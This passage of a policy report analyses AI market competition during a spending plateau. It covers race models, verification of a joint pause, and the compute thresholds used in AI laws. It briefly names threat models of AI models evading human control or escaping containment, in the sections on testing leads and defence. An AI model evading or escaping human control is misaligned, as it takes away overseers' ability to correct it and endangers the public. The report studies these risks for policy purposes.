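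Control over distribution looks more durable. In September, Moonshot was discussing a deal for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 and share the revenue, according to People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026). Zhang reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue, which would have left the cloud companies with at least 70%. Google and Microsoft can also build their own models into software that people already use. Pilz and colleagues point out that these users may stay even when a competitor's model is just as good, because switching is inconvenient.

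Customer data may help too, because conversations show a developer where its model fails. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see conversations on other companies' servers. By mid-September, for example, Z.ai was handling only about a fifth of the OpenRouter traffic for its GLM-5.3-Flash. It is unclear how much this information improves a model, and developers can check some coding or science tasks automatically, without customers.

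A small lead in quality would still be valuable in contests such as trading, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Cloud companies now offer software that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. This takes routine work away from the leaders but leaves them the hardest tasks, which pay best. As capability gaps narrowed during a plateau, fewer tasks would need the best model, so distribution and serving capacity would probably protect the leaders for longer than quality would.

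### A scenario in which frontier costs keep rising

Matsuoka's study, published in July 2026, describes a future without a plateau in frontier spending. The largest training runs become far more expensive by 2030, while models close to the previous frontier become very cheap. The calculation starts with a frontier run costing $1.5 billion in 2026 and multiplies compute by 2.5 every year. If the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, the 2030 run costs:

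$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion

If a memory shortage limits the yearly fall to 10%, the cost reaches $38 billion. Matsuoka's scenario already includes a considerable slowdown, with compute growing only half as fast as the recent fivefold rate. At fivefold growth, the same formula would give almost $300 billion.

Matsuoka starts with a cost of $40 million for a model that matches the previous frontier and assumes that this cost falls by 40% a year, to about $5 million in 2030. These figures cover distillation and reinforcement learning on top of an existing open-weight model, which someone else has to pay for first. A follower that trains its own model from scratch needs much more money. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as their American rivals.

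The next table applies the same assumptions to a case in which spending on the largest runs stops rising in 2028.

| Matsuoka's conclusion for 2030 | If frontier spending levels off in 2028 |
|---|---|
| A frontier run costs $18 billion to $38 billion | It costs about $5 billion to $8 billion |
| Matching the previous frontier costs about $5 million | Still true if developers keep releasing strong open-weight models |
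| The first cost is 3,600 to 7,400 times the second | The ratio is about 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Expensive models keep a separate premium market | Less likely, because followers can close the quality gap |
| Owners of paid-off chips can undercut newcomers | Still true if there are spare chips |

The prediction of cheap, good-enough models is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the leaders' budgets. But it requires open releases, which could become rarer. K3's licence already requires companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

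The premium market depends on whether the leaders' prices fall along with those of cheap models. Matsuoka calculates what share of tokens would have to sell at premium prices for chips bought in 2028 and 2029 to break even. If premium prices hold, the share is 10% to 17%, within the 10% to 20% that Matsuoka considers plausible. If premium prices fall with cheap models' prices, staying seven times as high, the share rises to between 21% and 38% in the memory-shortage case. After a plateau, followers would own many of the chips bought in those years, so a price collapse could hurt them.

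Matsuoka also calculates that use of AI, counted in tokens, must roughly double every year to keep planned data centres busy, partly because each token needs about 30% less data movement every year. If a plateau slowed the growth of capacity to 15% a year, use would have to grow only about 1.6-fold a year (1.15 divided by 0.7). A plateau therefore lowers the risk of a glut, unless weak demand caused the plateau. Matsuoka puts the chance of a crash in AI prices and investment at 25%, but this is a personal judgement, not an output of the model.

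### Telling lasting competition from a brief narrowing

A price cut is evidence of competition only if it exceeds the fall in costs. Zhou reports that Chinese developers cut prices by as much as 99% within six months, but DeepSeek's September model needed only a quarter as much of one kind of fast memory as its predecessor. Zhang reports that Z.ai's margin on selling access to its models rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Lower costs therefore explain at least some of the cuts. A large cut in the price of the leaders' best models, together with falling margins, would be better evidence of competition. Matsuoka treats a cut of more than 30% as a warning.

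Switching is better measured in revenue than in tokens, because a company can move most of its tokens to a cheap model and still spend most of its money on an expensive one. Switching may also be temporary. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. Customers who switch that easily can switch back when the leader releases its next model. A shift that lasted through two such releases would be much stronger evidence of a lasting effect on competition than one measured in the month after a follower's launch.

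New models are also weaker evidence of market entry than new companies that last. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October K3.1 Pro overtook models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That shows the ranking can change quickly, but Moonshot was already an established developer and still depended on outside capital.

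| Check | Sign of lasting competition | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Leaders cut flagship prices faster than costs fall | Large cuts in China, but a wide gap to the strongest Claude models |
| Switching | Followers' share of revenue rises through two new releases by the leaders | Large share of tokens on OpenRouter, small share of revenue |
| Entry | New developers pay for several generations of models from their own income | Many strong models, mostly funded by investors or parent companies |
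| Exit | Developers that leave don't restore the survivors' margins | SpaceXAI and Meta are moving into renting out compute |

Exit is the hardest of these to interpret. Intense competition drives out weak developers, so a healthy market can lose a few. But if the remaining developers then raise prices and nobody new enters, the low prices that competition brought were temporary.

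## Assessing the effect on safety

The competition that lowers prices also affects how careful developers can be. A leader far ahead of its rivals can hold back a model that does badly in tests and still be first. If rivals are only a few weeks behind, it can lose customers with each week it spends testing. But a plateau would also slow progress at the frontier, and several strong developers would provide some protection that a single leader can't.

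Little of this has been measured. Analysts have measured how far followers lag behind the leaders, and one experiment had people compete in a simplified race. The rest comes from game theory and scenarios, using inputs the modellers chose.

### Using a lead for testing

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control, to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders on compute. Protection then depends on how long it takes someone malicious or careless to gain the same capability. Until then, the leader can test its model, warn the government and help prepare defences. At the lags measured in 2026, it would have about six months to do this, or four in cybersecurity. Testing the model privately before release gives the leader extra time.

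Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to make developers use some of this time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could sell a significantly more capable model but couldn't use it to improve its future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

A wait of two to three months takes up a third to a half of a six-month lead. A leader would still be ahead after one wait, but leaders release several models a year and the delays add up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would in total delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These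 are medians of very wide distributions. The second delay would use up most of a six-month lead if followers kept their present pace, but they would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from the leader.

The effect of a delay depends more on which work it stops than on how long it lasts. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, which Lifland estimates would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also postponed its next big pretraining run by six weeks, but its other research continues, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

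A spending plateau could leave the leader less time to wait. In the earlier calculation, a follower that kept its research at the old speed would end up about 3 index points behind a leader with a flat budget. At the leader's new pace of 7.5 points a year, that is a lead of a little under five months, and a 90-day wait would use nearly two thirds of it. If the lead disappeared, the leader could wait only by letting the follower pass it.

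A lead also does little for safety unless the leader uses it to reduce risk. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened its own safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up.

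How much the length of the lead matters depends on how long safety work takes. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slower development, which no current lead could provide, so he wants a deal with China. If Lifland is right, shortening the lead from six months to three would make little difference. But those three months would be valuable if a few more months of testing per model would catch most serious problems, as Amodei's proposal implies.

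The effect on safety also depends on when a leader uses its lead. Gan simulates the final 18 months before AI surpasses human experts in every field, starting from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a lone leader at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a follower also racing, the global chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start to do safety research, the global chance falls to 29%. But a rule that limits the leader's risk in each month raises it to 97%, even though the chance that the leader itself causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. Such a rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

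These results assume that the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, the early pause still leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the timing of a pause matters than that any particular pause would work.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far competing teams would cut safety to be first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

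A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so at μ = 5 two teams can differ in skill by up to five times that gain.

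Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. At e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

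More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Developers publish benchmark results and sell their models, so they know roughly how good their rivals are, which makes the last row the most realistic. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-placed team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety). With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 1, and a lead of 0.1 allows 0.2. Teams in third place and below don't affect the result. If a plateau brought ten new developers to a tenth of the leader's compute, the risk in this model would stay the same unless one of them became the leader's closest rival.

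The best score always wins in that model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably better performance wins. If two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety level by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 1, to 73% when m is 5 and to 98% when m is 20. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by lowering its safety level, and risk usually rises with m.

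Decisiveness also determines whether it's dangerous for rivals to know each other's strength. Rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart in strength, but cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, knowing each other's strength is safer than not knowing when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above that. When races are less decisive, even equally capable rivals choose much more safety.

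False beliefs about a rival can be dangerous too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

A plateau could make a small lead in AI less valuable. If models improve slowly and followers match each advance within months, a leader has less reason to take risks to stay ahead. The opposite could happen if a small lead allowed one developer to automate its research and pull away.

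The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In AI, followers release powerful systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the outcome, both sides invested less in safety, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit.

A closer race can be safer when rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a new technology now or wait until they understand its risks. In the model, a very hostile laggard that is fairly capable but still behind will gamble on an unsafe version, because it may not win otherwise. If it catches up, it no longer has to gamble, and the shared risk falls. But a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have a real chance, uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

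People in an experiment also took more risks when they were behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people raced in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but increased their own chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

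The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The effect of falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, and it was less consistent than the effect of the opponent's last move. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. The players risked only their own winnings, while a developer's mistake can harm everyone. Companies might therefore behave worse than the players, or face much more outside pressure to behave better.

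A narrowing gap therefore makes the follower less desperate but gives the leader less room to be careful. In the models, the effect on the leader is the bigger concern when a small advantage decides the race and everyone can see how close it is.

### More developers making their own decisions

Even developers that aren't racing can make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of making a grave error in a given year, such as releasing a model that gives reliable help with a biological attack. The chance that at least one of n developers makes such an error is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 14% for three developers and 54% for fifteen. Five to ten developers near the frontier is more likely, and the chance is then 23% to 40%.

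The total risk for fifteen developers would stay at 14% only if each reduced its own chance of an error to about 1%. Newcomers with small safety teams are unlikely to be five times as careful as today's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes were near the frontier, but cheaper compute would let more of them reach it.

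The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs, so they share blind spots. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety method used by everyone is flawed. Each developer has a 10% chance of a grave error if the method is flawed, and no chance otherwise. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one error among fifteen developers falls from 54% to 40%. The average number of errors stays the same, so when errors happen, there are more of them at once.

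A related problem arises when each developer can take an irreversible step alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning developers may each judge whether releasing a model's weights would do more good than harm. If any one of them releases the weights, the release cannot be undone, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one.

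For example, suppose a release has a true value of −1, meaning it would do harm, and each developer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would mistakenly think the release is beneficial 16% of the time. With three developers judging independently, at least one would make this mistake 40% of the time, and with fifteen, 93% of the time. If three developers instead averaged their estimates and acted together, they would be wrong 4% of the time, and fifteen would almost never be wrong.

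Having more developers is therefore dangerous if each can act alone but helpful if they have to agree. Developers could get part of this benefit without a formal veto by sharing test results before a release. Racing makes such sharing less likely because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, it encourages secrecy. The curse also matters less when a developer can undo its decision, for example by withdrawing a model that runs only on its own servers.

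### Why a joint pause gets harder to maintain

An agreement could remove the pressure to race. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in developing frontier models. Gan examines how long two rival countries could maintain such a pause, and finds that doing so becomes harder over time even if neither cheats.

If both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, a follower that secretly resumes development can use all the chips it has bought since the pause began. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Over those two years, the visible gap between their models would stay the same, but the time to respond to cheating would fall by more than half.

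The shorter that time is, the more monitoring the agreement needs. If inspectors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a value of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A cheater that is caught ends up in an open race. Cheating then doesn't pay if

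m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.056, which means w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

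At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret programme has only a 32% chance of being found in time. The follower complies because the possible gain isn't worth that risk, but if it cheated anyway, it could still succeed. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of finding a secret programme in time would need far more monitoring.

Gan shows how the date changes with the assumptions:

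| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation can't start |
| Leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research is 27% as fast as the leader's, up from 13% | 8.0 |
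| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation can't start |

The last two rows matter most for a plateau. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in only 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow down near the frontier as copying does. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between such rivals possible again, at least at the start.

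But a plateau would also slow the growth of compute, which is fourfold a year in the model. If both countries' compute grew only at the hardware rate of 1.49 times a year, the catch-up time given by the same follower equation would start at about 14 months, fall to 11.5 months after two years, and take more than six years to reach the limit of 6.9 months. If the follower also doubled its spending every year, the catch-up time would reach that limit around month 25. An agreement that started early in a plateau, while the follower was still well behind in compute, would therefore last longer than one made during today's boom, but an agreement that started near parity in compute might not work at all.

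These dates are not forecasts, because the lag and the catch-up time rest on judgement, and Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The main example also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen models, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If the follower's time to respond also shrinks, cooperation may end at month 12.4. With the scenario's own, much higher catastrophe risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower would know it.

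Countries could also make a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact and finds that, when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

### What slower leaders and stronger followers could improve

A leader improving by 7.5 index points a year instead of 14 would take 22 months to make what is now a year's progress. That would give researchers ten more months to study each generation of models before the next. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger of every later model by 64%. That figure depends on the AI Futures Project's estimate of what regulation could achieve, but it is plausible that more research time would make later models safer. The benefit comes from the leader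 slowing down rather than from the followers catching up. It would shrink if leaders facing flat budgets cut safety research first, or if automated research kept their models improving at the old pace.

Safety methods can spread from leaders to followers, just as capabilities can. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader slows down and spends more on safety, but the follower keeps developing AI after the leader has finished. The chance of catastrophe is 90%, but it falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. Leaders could therefore reduce the danger from followers considerably by publishing their safety methods while protecting their other research.

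Amodei says good safety practices can spread through hiring. Other companies became much more interested in one of Anthropic's practices after losing recruits who told them it had attracted them to Anthropic. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and Amodei adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company. Still, several developers with similar models could check one another's claims, and customers and employees could leave a careless developer without giving up much capability.

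A narrower lead also limits how much power one company can gain from AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei, who wants to slow the race, runs the company that is winning it. A leader with no close rival could decide alone who gets its strongest models and what they may be used for. Governments would also find it harder to resist such a company, since they would have nobody else to buy from.

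How much followers protect against a concentration of power depends on who controls them. Five strong developers in one country might all have to obey the same government. Amodei worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A follower controlled by such a state could spread power between countries while concentrating it at home. Diffusion does most to limit concentration if the followers are independent of both the leader and the leader's government.

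Leaders can also use their stronger models for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The government tests of Kimi K3 suggest that this was possible in 2026, because a defender with one of the strongest American models could find many weaknesses that an attacker using K3 would miss.

This works only if the defender's lead is longer than the time needed to fix the problem. Finding a flaw may take hours, but the software's owner still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Hospitals and factories often run equipment they can't easily update. If the lead fell from four months to one, attackers would have equally capable models while many systems were still exposed.

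Defence against biological attacks can fail even when the defenders' AI has a long lead. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, and get it to millions of people. A better model can speed up the design, but much of the other work is physical. Defence is also unreliable against AI that escapes human control, because the stronger model meant to contain it might have the same fault. For these dangers, preventing access matters more than staying ahead, especially since published weights cannot be recalled.

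### When a narrower lead raises or lowers risk

A narrower lead is most dangerous when the closest follower is hostile, everyone can see that the race is close, and a small advantage could decide it. The leader then has a strong reason to skip testing that it had time for when its lead was wider. Risk also rises if followers publish the weights of models with capabilities that are hard to defend against. One capable follower is enough to create either danger, so counting developers can miss most of the risk.

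Losing the lead matters much less if the leader wasn't using it for safety, or if it would have been too short for the work required. A narrower lead can improve safety if it stops a desperate follower from taking reckless risks or prevents one company from becoming too powerful. Risk is also lower if developers share safety methods and test results, and if dangerous releases need more than one developer's approval. Slower growth in compute helps countries trying to agree on a pause, but near-equal compute makes monitoring much more demanding.

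In the financial plateau that banks forecast for 2028, export controls would probably keep Chinese followers well short of parity for several years. The extra time for safety research would then probably outweigh the harm from a slightly shorter lead, as long as automated research didn't make up for the missing compute. The net effect on safety would get worse as hostile followers approached parity, especially if they published their weights. The early years of a plateau would therefore be the best time to set up monitoring and negotiate an agreement.

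## Setting compute thresholds when more developers can cross them

Governments can only monitor developers they know about. Several laws identify them by training compute. Once a training run passes a set number of FLOP, the developer has to report on the model, assess its risks or open it to inspection. Lawmakers chose these thresholds when only a few companies could reach them. After a five-year spending plateau, much smaller companies and public laboratories could reach them too.

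### A cheap first filter

Training compute can identify models that deserve a closer look, but it can't show whether they are dangerous. Kumar and Manning recommend it for this initial screening because it correlates with what a model can do and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development.

A developer can also calculate training compute in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU's AI Act relies on this. Training takes so much planning that developers should know before they finish that they will pass the threshold. Testing a model's abilities can't give such early notice, because the model has to exist first.

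A compute threshold is a simple filter, so it creates paperwork for the developers of some large models that turn out to be harmless, and it misses small models that are dangerous.

### The laws in December 2026

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The law then treats the model as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't that capable, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

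Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amendment that year postponed some other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

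New York copied both numbers in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and makes the large developers pay for the office that supervises them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
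| Company-size test | None | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Highest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Changing the line | The Commission can do it by delegated act | A state agency makes yearly recommendations from 2027 | The supervising office makes yearly recommendations from 2028 |

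The US federal government briefly had its own compute threshold. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which put requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the framework later that year.

Some strong models are already below these thresholds. If California counts compute the way Sam McCandlish does, most Claude models released in 2026 aren't "frontier models" under SB 53. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold, well within the estimate's margin of error.

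### What five years do to a fixed number

At Grok 4's cost of $500 million for 5×10^26 FLOP, a run at California's line cost about $100 million in 2025. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49 times a year, the same run costs much less five years later:

$100 million / 1.49^5 ≈ $14 million

The 90% interval for the hardware rate gives a range of $8 million to $22 million. The cost of a training run at the EU's threshold would fall from $10 million to about $1.4 million. The European Commission's estimate of the current cost is higher, in the tens of millions, but it would fall by the same factor.

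This happens whether or not the leaders stop raising their budgets, but if they do stop, a fixed threshold goes out of date much more slowly as a marker of the frontier. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. After five years, the largest run will be about 31,000 times the threshold if it keeps growing fivefold a year, but only 73 times the threshold if budgets are flat.

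A compute threshold does not stop models trained with that amount of compute from becoming more capable. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising 2.8 times a year, a given amount of compute will achieve in five years what takes 172 times as much today. A developer could then match a present-day model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using about 6×10^23, for roughly $80,000.

That last figure is a long extrapolation from a rate that predates reasoning models. Fogelson and colleagues also cite research finding that many improvements in methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a small run may gain less. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the run would cost less than $1 million and stay below every threshold in the table.

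A regulator would have to multiply the compute threshold by 1.49 each year to keep the cost of a training run at the threshold constant, but divide it by 2.8 each year to keep the capability of models at the threshold constant. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, which explains the threshold's purpose, calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" without distinguishing between them, although the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it.

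The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a compute threshold that would have risen over time, probably unintentionally. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the act covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Under the New York State Senate's original text, developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have determined which models were covered. After five years at the hardware rate, a developer could have used 7×10^26 FLOP to train a model before the law applied.

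That first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text has no such clause, so a distilled model counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself. Distillation saves followers compute, which therefore also helps keep their models below the threshold.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

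A frontier-relative threshold is set at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, then covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The advantage is that the regulator's workload stays steady, at about 15 models a year in their forecast, while the number of new models above any fixed threshold grows each year.

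During the boom, such a line would rise about fivefold a year. Once the leaders' budgets levelled off, it would rise only at the rate of hardware improvement, but even that would take developers off the regulator's list while their models were still improving. Suppose a follower trains each new model with the same amount of compute, twice the line's starting level. The line would pass that amount after about 21 months, and the follower would leave the list. By then, better methods would make its newest model as capable as one that would have needed six times as much compute at the start.

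Whether that is a mistake depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. The leader's later progress doesn't make such a model safer. Other harms depend on how the attacker compares with the defender, as when an attack has to adapt to active defences. In those cases, a follower's model may become less dangerous as the leader's improves, provided defenders can use the leader's model.

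The regulator also has to know the size of the largest training run, which developers rarely publish. If the forum guess for Claude Mythos 5 is right, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be more than twice as high as it would be if Grok 4 still holds the record. Whether the law covers a developer between those two thresholds would depend on whether an unconfirmed guess is right.

California's SB 53 leans towards regulating models at the frontier, though its definition of "frontier model" doesn't say so. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, how to update that definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. As long as frontier training runs keep growing, this requirement favours a higher compute threshold. But in the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies,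 or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That would probably happen if spending plateaued.

### Seven developers before and after

The next table shows seven hypothetical developers over five years of a plateau. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million at the start, and all seven buy the same chips and learn the same methods. Only the cash-rich follower raises its training budget, by a factor of 1.5 each year. The first four developers have more than $500 million in revenue. The capability rule covers any model at least as capable as the leader's model at the start.

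| Developer and starting budget for its largest run | Run at start (FLOP) | Run after 5 years (FLOP) | Above 10^26 | At least a tenth of the largest run | Above 10^26, with $500 million in revenue | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $1 billion | 1×10^27 | 7.3×10^27 | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Second developer, $500 million | 5×10^26 | 3.7×10^27 | Always | Always | Always | Later |
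| Cash-rich follower, $80 million | 8×10^25 | 4.5×10^27 | Later | Later | Later | Later |
| Car manufacturer, $30 million | 3×10^25 | 2.2×10^26 | Later | Never | Later | Later |
| Start-up, $20 million | 2×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | Later | Never | Never | Later |
| State laboratory, $15 million | 1.5×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Later | Never | Never | Later |
| Small software company, $2 million | 2×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | Never | Never | Never | Later |
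| **Developers covered** | | | **2, then 6** | **2, then 3** | **2, then 4** | **1, then 7** |

The EU's lower line would cover six of them at the start and all seven after five years.

The small software company's $2 million run is equivalent to 2.5 times the leader's starting compute once better methods are included, yet no threshold set at 10^26 FLOP or relative to the frontier ever covers it. This doesn't matter if the leader's first model was safe for anyone to have, but if that model could help with a biological attack, the frontier-relative rule doesn't cover four developers that can now offer the same help.

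The outcome depends on methods spreading to everyone. If the leaders kept their best methods secret, the capability column would fill up more slowly, but the other three columns would be unaffected.

### Choosing a rule

The EU has 36 people to enforce its AI Act, according to Stan's July 2026 article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If one thorough review takes a person a year, they could review 36 models a year working on nothing else. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and 34 above 10^26. Their forecasts have been too high so far, and a plateau might lower the numbers further, but a review could also take longer than a person-year.

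| Choice | What it catches | What it misses | Staff | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the number | All large runs, including newcomers' | Efficient and distilled models | About 34 reviewers at 10^26, 48 at 10^25 | A growing backlog, or leading models below the line |
| Raise it on a schedule | Runs that are still expensive | Cheap runs that keep getting better | Fewer each year if the line outpaces developers | The line passes the largest run |
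| Tie it to the frontier | Leaders and their closest rivals | Followers with flat budgets | About 15 reviewers, plus staff to establish the largest run | Exempt models pass tests for dangerous abilities |
| Add a company-size test | Developers that can afford compliance | State laboratories and investor-funded start-ups | Fewer than for the number alone | An exempt developer reaches the frontier |
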